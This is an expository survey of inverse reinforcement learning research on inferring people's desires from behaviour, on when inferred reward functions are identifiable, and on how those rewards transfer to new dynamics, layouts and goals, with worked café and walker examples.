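Even predicting someone's behaviour perfectly would not show how many desires they have. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly on 99% of days. A model that has her goal right but is slightly wrong about how she pursues it could easily do worse.

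A model with two reward functions, one for enjoying boring work and another that takes over on the last day, could predict her behaviour correctly on all 100 days. It would still be wrong about her desires, since she has only one. If someone gave her the result on day 50, she would stop working, but the model would predict 49 more days of boring tasks.

Models based on the real causes may not predict better, even in finer detail. Steinhardt and Evans accept that it is reasonable to expect they eventually would, but give a counterexample from the study of language. Linguistic theory describes sentences as trees of nested phrases, yet models that treated a sentence as a simple sequence of words predicted the next word better.

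Short recordings of many different people make it even harder to count desires. Steinhardt and Evans compare such recordings to election polls. If a candidate's support rises by two percentage points, 2% of voters may have switched to her, or 6% may have switched to her while 4% switched away. Similarly, if more people head for water in one recording than in an earlier recording of other people, the recordings don't show how many individuals changed their minds, or how often.

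### Brain recordings and people's own reports

Evidence from outside the recorded behaviour could help. Like Ke and colleagues, Wu and colleagues compared their inferred rewards with dopamine measurements from mice exploring an arena. The average inferred reward for moving from one behaviour to another, such as from grooming to sniffing, correlated at about 0.3 with the average dopamine level. Their inferred reward distributions were also closer in shape to the dopamine distributions than a Bayesian method's were.

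Some of this similarity in shape may be built in. The researchers allowed the reward distribution to be lopsided because earlier work had found that dopamine signals are lopsided. They also report that the dopamine distribution for a given pair of behaviours often has several peaks, whereas the lopsided bell curve they use for reward can have only one. Several peaks could arise if a mouse wants different things at different times, or if dopamine depends on something that the list of behaviours leaves out, such as the mouse's location.

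Two of the five reward functions in Ke and colleagues' switching model had somewhat higher correlations with dopamine. A model with several rewards and a model with one random reward therefore both match the brain recordings to some extent. The researchers calculated the correlations in different ways, so the higher figures don't show that the mice had several desires. A better test would compare how well the two models predict dopamine in the same held-out recordings. Even then, we would have to assume that dopamine measures what a mouse wants.

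People can also explain their own behaviour. Asking the woman whether she knew the café was closed, or whether she went in to escape the rain, could quickly rule out some explanations. Her answers are less reliable about what she wants overall. Mindermann and Armstrong cite studies in which the order of the questions changed people's assessments of their own values, and others in which people failed to notice their own biases. So a Switcher who says she changed her mind every round may be describing real changes of desire, or may be making sense of erratic choices afterwards.

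### Which desires to count

How many desires a person has also depends on what counts as a desire. Butlin, in *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021), distinguishes several ways people value things. They are disposed to make certain choices. They have attitudes such as desires and preferences (judgements that one thing is better than another). Their brains may also unconsciously assign values to actions and outcomes. Butlin uses "reward function" for something more basic, an innate disposition to treat certain things as valuable when learning what else to value. People typically have this disposition towards food and some kinds of social contact, but they learn to value books and ice cream.

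On this view, one reward function in the brain could give rise to a hundred desires. Butlin notes, however, that people are widely thought to have several systems for learning values, and if these use different reward functions, there is no single human reward function to find. He adds that reinforcement learning may be a poor model of human choice, in which case people may have no reward functions at all. A reward function inferred from an adult's behaviour would probably include her learned liking for ice cream, so it wouldn't be the innate one that Butlin describes.

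Supporters of rational choice theory, the standard approach in economics, can reply that choice depends on a person's overall preference. Someone with many desires still has to choose one option, and a single utility function represents her choices if they meet certain consistency conditions. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated Danish consumers' preferences about cars from their behaviour under high taxes, and used the estimates to simulate other tax rates. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether a buyer's wishes for comfort and status are one desire or two, as long as the estimated trade-offs still hold under the new taxes.

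Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people often construct their preferences when they have to choose. In their model, a person evaluates the options by each of her values separately, then weighs the values against one another as far as she can, in a way that depends on the context, and then decides. Two people with the same values, or one person on two occasions, may therefore weigh those values differently and make different choices. A switching model could wrongly infer a new intention from each way of weighing them.

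They argue that people sometimes can't weigh their values against one another at all. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one with material security but no political freedom. A person may find neither option better without finding them equally good. If they were equal, a small improvement to one, such as an extra 100 euros, would make it better. But she might still be undecided.

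The difference would be hard to detect from behaviour alone. If the 100 euros are worth 0.01 to someone who finds the options equally good, then under a Boltzmann policy with β = 1 they raise her probability of choosing the improved option from 50% to 50.25%. An observer would need well over 100,000 such choices to distinguish her reliably from someone who can't compare the options and chooses at random. Few people face that choice more than once.

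## What carries over to a new task

A woman can walk to café A, one block away, or to café B, three blocks away, where her friend usually sits. Coffee adds 3 to her reward, her friend's company adds 4, and each block she walks subtracts 1. Café A gives her 3 − 1 = 2 and café B gives her 3 + 4 − 3 = 4, so she goes to B.

An observer could explain this with place values, a reward of 3 for being at A and 7 for being at B. He could also use feature values, 3 for coffee and 4 for company. On this street the two descriptions give exactly the same numbers. Whether they still agree depends on what changes:

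- New dynamics: her desires are the same, but her actions have different consequences. For example, a bridge closes and the walk to B becomes six blocks.
- A new layout: the same goods are in different places. For example, her friend moves to A.
- New goals: she wants something else. For example, she quarrels with her friend, whose company is now worth nothing to her.

| Situation | Place values predict | Feature values predict | What she does |
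|---|---|---|---|
| Original street | A 2, B 4 | A 2, B 4 | Goes to B |
| Bridge closed | A 2, B 1 | A 2, B 1 | Goes to A |
| Friend at A | A 2, B 4 | A 6, B 0 | Goes to A |
| Quarrel | A 2, B 4 | A 2, B 4 | Goes to A |

With place values, the observer still predicts that she will go to B after her friend has left it. He could not have predicted the quarrel from the old recordings, but once he notices it, he has to revise only the weight for company. The new weight applies wherever the friend sits.

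A single reward function can keep her two desires apart. The feature values form one, a weighted sum of "coffee" and "friend". The problem is describing the world by places, and several reward functions attached to places would fail in the same way. The feature values, reward vectors with new weights, and logical expressions on new maps all carry over because they refer to things that also exist in the new setting.

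### How to measure transfer

The usual measure is value loss, as in Vroman's driving tests, but calculated in the new environment. When the friend moves to A, a machine that uses place values goes to B and gets 0 instead of 6, so its value loss is 6. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) calls a reward function ε-transferable to a set of environments if this loss is at most ε in each of them.

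Prediction on held-out data from the same task doesn't measure transfer to a new one. Place values and feature values predict the same choice probabilities on the original street, so no number of further mornings there would distinguish them. Holding out some of the mornings shows whether a model has fitted noise in the data. To test transfer, the observer has to hold out situations instead, for example by fitting the model on mornings when the friend is at B and testing it on mornings when she is at A. The mouse studies held out only sequences from the same labyrinth.

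Real people's true reward functions are unknown, but researchers can test a model by changing the conditions people face and checking whether it predicts how they respond. Rawat and Rust cite field experiments in which a model estimated from the control group accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change.

A small loss doesn't guarantee good predictions. Suppose an observer's estimates of the woman's values, including the penalty for walking, are all three times too large. The best choice is still the same in every layout, so a machine that always takes it has zero loss. But a Boltzmann policy with the same β would assign far too much probability to that choice when predicting what she will do. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's version of the loss detects this error because it includes a bonus for random choices and compares the resulting policies.

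### Watching the same person in two environments

Most of the proofs about transfer concern new dynamics and assume that the demonstrator has one reward function that stays the same in every environment. They can also cover a new layout if the states describe what is at each place. For example, if the states are "coffee alone" and "coffee with friend", moving the friend changes only the dynamics, meaning which state each walk leads to. The proofs don't apply if the states are "at A" and "at B", because moving her then changes the reward function.

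Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much freedom one environment leaves. They consider a demonstrator who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, and assume that the observer knows her policy exactly. For any choice of a number v(s) for each state, exactly one reward function gives that policy and makes v(s) the value of each state:

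r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × v(s′)

Here λ is the weight of the randomness bonus. A grid with 100 states and four actions has 400 rewards. The policy gives only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the 100 values v(s) can be chosen freely. This is the same freedom that potential shaping allows.

A second environment can remove it. Take the hungry walker at the crossroads, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a sandwich known to be worth 5. Let x be her reward for setting off towards the square and y her reward for the hot meal there. Her choices show how walking on compares with the sandwich, which gives

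x + 0.9y = 5.4

Both x = 0, y = 6 and x = 9, y = −4 satisfy this. Now watch her on a road that turns out to be blocked half the time, in which case she gets nothing more. If her choices there show that walking on is worth 2.7, then

x + 0.45y = 2.7

Subtracting gives 0.45y = 2.7, so y is 6 and x is 0. She likes hot meals.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) had already proposed letting the observer choose the environments in which to watch someone. Cao and colleagues proved that two sufficiently different environments determine the reward function up to a constant, as do two different discount factors in the same environment. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Rolland, Viano and colleagues turned "sufficiently different" into a condition that a computer can check. With n states,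 the two environments have 2n unknown state values between them. Comparing the two policies gives linear equations for these values, and the equations must leave only one degree of freedom, which corresponds to adding the same constant to every reward. On a 100-state grid, changing the chance of a random slip from 20% to 40% was enough to meet this condition.

These results hold only if the walker has the same desires in both environments. Suppose she was less hungry on the blocked road, so a meal was worth only 3 to her. Walking on would then be worth 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, and the same subtraction would give y = 9 and x = −2.7. The observer would wrongly conclude that she loves hot meals and hates setting off. An observer who thinks a person switches between intentions therefore has to see each intention in two environments, and sort the recordings correctly by intention before comparing them.

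### When the environments are too similar

With a limited number of recordings, satisfying the condition isn't enough. Suppose the second road is blocked only 1% of the time, which in principle still determines x and y. With β = 0.5, a walker who likes hot meals would walk on 54.3% of the time and one who likes setting off 55.4% of the time, so telling them apart would take thousands of choices. On the road that is blocked half the time, the figures are 24% and 75%.

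Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example in which the error is as bad as possible. The demonstrator gets a reward in only one of two states. In both training environments, her actions have almost no effect on where she goes next, so she acts almost at random. The reversed reward function, which penalises the good state, explains this behaviour nearly as well as the true one, even though the two environments satisfy the condition of Rolland and colleagues. In a third environment, she could stay in the good state indefinitely. A machine that maximised the reversed reward would leave the good state whenever it could and spend only every other step in it.

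They therefore measure how different two environments are instead of asking only whether they differ. The shaping terms that leave behaviour unchanged in one environment form a flat subspace in the space of all reward functions, like a plane in ordinary space. A second environment has its own subspace, and the two always share the constant rewards. The relevant quantity is the next smallest angle between them, θ. If the learned reward function makes the behaviour in both training environments optimal to within ε̂, the loss in any other environment is at most

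C × ε̂ / sin²(θ/2)

where C depends on the decision process. When θ is small, halving it makes this guarantee four times weaker.

A reward function learned in a single training environment also provably carries over to new dynamics that are close enough to the old, meaning that the largest angle between the two subspaces is small. This supports the common practice of reusing a reward function after a minor change in the dynamics.

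The guarantees are weak in absolute terms. For a demonstrator with four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, one factor in C is 4¹², or about 17 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that this is a worst-case bound, and their experiment was more encouraging. They learned a reward function from two simulated demonstrators on a grid, one in a north wind and one in an east wind. They then tested it in a south wind and on a windless grid where each action moved the agent in a new direction. Transfer to both improved as stronger training winds increased the angle.

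When few demonstrations can be collected, the choice of environments matters. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose from a fixed list of environments, such as versions of a driving simulator with different road conditions. The learner first requests demonstrations in each environment in turn until its estimate of the feature weights is good enough to guide the choice. It then repeatedly picks the environment where demonstrations would be most informative about weights that matter for transfer and are still uncertain. They proved that, after the first phase, the largest loss in any listed environment shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations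 than the alternatives for equally good transfer. It assumes that the learner knows the right features, the dynamics and how random the demonstrator is.

### Rewards that nobody can recover or needs to

Some parts of a reward function have no effect on behaviour. Suppose the woman enjoys sunshine. Nothing she does changes the weather, so her enjoyment adds the same amount to every option and can't affect her choice of café. Rolland and colleagues proved that if the state includes something like the weather, which changes independently of everything else, observing behaviour in any number of environments isn't enough to determine the full reward function.

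For many predictions this is harmless. Rolland and colleagues also found exactly when the behaviour in two environments is enough to act optimally in a third. It is enough if watching the demonstrator in the third environment would not narrow down the possible reward functions any further. In that case, every reward function that fits the first two environments leads to the best policy in the third. Otherwise, at least one of them leads to a worse policy. Rawat and Rust summarise the condition as linearly independent transition matrices, but that is a different condition from the one in the theorem.

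They tested this on a grid where the wind changes at random, whatever the agent does. After four demonstrators, each with a different mix of wind directions, adding more gave no new information. The recovered rewards were still wrong, but they led to the optimal policy under wind conditions that none of the demonstrators had faced. Similarly, not knowing that the woman likes sunshine doesn't matter until she can choose to live in a sunnier city.

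Another way to recover more of the reward is to restrict the form it can take. In a model of a firm that decides how much to invest, Rolland and colleagues couldn't determine the 8,000 separate rewards from two environments. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and new investment, they recovered the three weights exactly. For the walker, if we assume there is no reward for setting off, then x is 0 and a single road is enough to determine that the meal is worth 6.

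Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a 2018 method that Rawat and Rust describe, uses a restriction of this kind. It learns a reward and a shaping term as separate functions and keeps only the reward. In a simulation where researchers disabled two legs of a four-legged robot, the separated reward allowed the robot to learn to crawl, while a reward learned without the separation failed completely. The proof that the separation works assumes that each action has only one possible result and that the reward depends only on the state. If rewards can also depend on actions, a change in one function can cancel out a change in the other.

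### Wanting to be able to go back

All these results assume that some fixed reward function describes the demonstrator everywhere. Skalse and Abate proved that certain tasks have no such function. Their example is the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". The agent must keep a return possible but doesn't have to go back. They call tasks that depend on what is possible "modal".

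Their Theorem 3 shows that, in any single environment, some ordinary reward function ranks all policies as the modal task does. But no single ordinary reward function does so in every environment, unless the task's dependence on the dynamics is only nominal.

Suppose a tourist always wants to be able to walk back to her hotel. She avoids a garden because its only gate is a one-way turnstile. An observer can represent this as a penalty for entering the garden, which predicts her behaviour perfectly. If the city then opens a second gate that lets her leave, she will walk through the garden, but a machine using the penalty will still avoid it. If a landslide blocks the way back from the harbour, she will avoid the harbour, even though the observer recorded no penalty for it.

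The observer needs the feature "can get back from here", and has to recalculate it from the map whenever the map changes. Better ordinary features don't help, because the person being observed may not care about gardens or harbours. A weighted sum of several ordinary reward functions doesn't help either.

Skalse and Abate argue that a suitable reward function for each environment is not enough, because writing one means listing every state from which the agent can return. That requires the detailed knowledge of the environment that reinforcement learning is supposed to make unnecessary. An observer who combines recordings of the tourist from two cities faces a further difficulty, because the method of Cao and colleagues searches for one reward function behind both, and there isn't one.

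### Learning from earlier tasks

When the goal changes, the observer has to infer the new one, but can learn from earlier demonstrations what people usually want. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, treat the reward functions of different tasks as draws from one unknown distribution. They infer this distribution and the separate reward functions together, so each task's demonstrations also inform the estimates for the others.

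Suppose that earlier customers valued a friend's company at about 4, with a standard deviation of 1. The estimate from a new customer's few choices is 8, with a standard error of 2. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, the combined estimate is (4/1 + 8/4) / (1/1 + 1/4) = 4.8. This is sensible for a typical customer, but one who really does value company at 8 will need more recordings before the estimate gets close.

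Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf tested their approach on small random decision processes, with one 50-step demonstration per task. With 20 tasks, it lost less return than their earlier method, which assumed one reward function for all the demonstrations. As they added tasks, the new method improved and the earlier one slowly got worse. The experiment shows that demonstrations of related tasks help in inferring each task's reward function. It doesn't test the learned distribution on a new task, because they measured the loss only on the tasks that had supplied the demonstrations.

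Later methods do learn from earlier tasks and adapt to a new one. Meta-learning trains a system on many problems so that it can learn the next one from little data. *Basis for Intentions* (Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine, 2022) describes two 2019 methods, by Xu and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues, that train a system this way to infer reward functions from demonstrations, then adapt it to a new task using that task's demonstrations. Abdulhai and colleagues object that the training needs many demonstrations, which are expensive if people have to provide them.

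Their own method, BASIS, practises by ordinary reinforcement learning in a simulator, where the rewards are visible. It learns three things:

- Features φ, which the tasks share and which are enough to predict the reward in each of them.
- Weights w for each task, so that the reward is w · φ.
- Successor features ψ, the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect after an action, so that the action's value is w · ψ.

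In the café example, the features are coffee, company and blocks walked. Without discounting, going to B has the successor features (1, 1, 3). With the weights (3, 4, −1), its value is 3 + 4 − 3 = 4. For a customer with no interest in the friend, the weights are (3, 0, −1) and the value is 3 + 0 − 3 = 0. The successor features don't have to be recomputed when the weights change.

Given demonstrations of a new task, BASIS starts with the average of the weights from practice. It then adjusts w and ψ to make the demonstrated actions more likely, while keeping ψ consistent with φ.

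In one test, set on a grid with coloured fruit, each practice task rewarded only one kind of fruit, but the new demonstrator collected 80% red fruit and 20% orange. BASIS beat the final results of three other methods with less than a third of the demonstrations. After 10,000 demonstrations, its return was still 15 below the demonstrator's 40. In a driving simulator, BASIS kept to the demonstrator's preferred left lane 80% of the time, compared with 60% for the next best method.

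Earlier experience may not explain all of this advantage. A version of BASIS without practice matched or beat the other three methods in the fruit and motorway tests. It did badly only on a more complex roundabout, where practice clearly helped. The new goals were also new mixtures of familiar ones. Learning from someone who wanted a fruit that no practice task had rewarded would be a harder test, because the learned features might not distinguish that fruit from the background. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that the designer has to choose relevant practice tasks.

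BASIS was also tested only with unchanged dynamics. The successor features depend on what actions lead to, so they would have to change with the layout, though the features and the weights could stay the same. For example, when the friend moves, the successor features for going to A change from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 1, 1), and the value of going there rises from 2 to 6.

### New combinations of goals and dynamics

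Recent work tries to handle both changes at once. *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) describes a 2025 method, TraIRL, that learns one abstract description of the states in several tasks and defines a reward on it. That reward can be reused in a new task with a similar structure, without new demonstrations. ConTraIRL itself is meant for tasks that combine familiar parts in new ways. For example, the demonstrations might show a robot with normal joints running fast and one with a weak joint running slowly. The new task might then be to run fast with the weak joint.

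ConTraIRL learns two descriptions of each state, one that should depend only on the dynamics and one that should depend only on the goal. Training makes the goal descriptions similar for states from tasks with the same goal but different dynamics, and makes the dynamics descriptions similar for states from tasks with the same dynamics but different goals. In the new task, a state gets a high reward if its goal description resembles those from demonstrations of the same goal and its dynamics description resembles those from demonstrations with the same dynamics. The method achieved the highest return on four standard simulated robots and also outperformed its competitors on simulated tasks in which a robot assists a person.

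ConTraIRL needs the environment to label the dynamics, the goal and the current phase of the task, such as standing, walking or running. It also uses a few of the demonstrator's states from the new task. Its reward mixes what the demonstrator wants with how demonstrators usually move under the given dynamics. For example, it rewards both running fast and moving the way people with a weak joint do, though someone who wants to run fast doesn't also want to move that way.

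MSRD (2020), an earlier method that Gui and colleagues mention, divides the reward more usefully for someone who wants to know the desire itself. It separates a reward that all the demonstrators share from rewards for their individual strategies. For the robot arm that Mone and colleagues studied, the shared reward would ideally represent reaching the target, and the individual rewards would represent keeping the elbow up or down. An observer could then use the shared reward for a new robot with no elbow.
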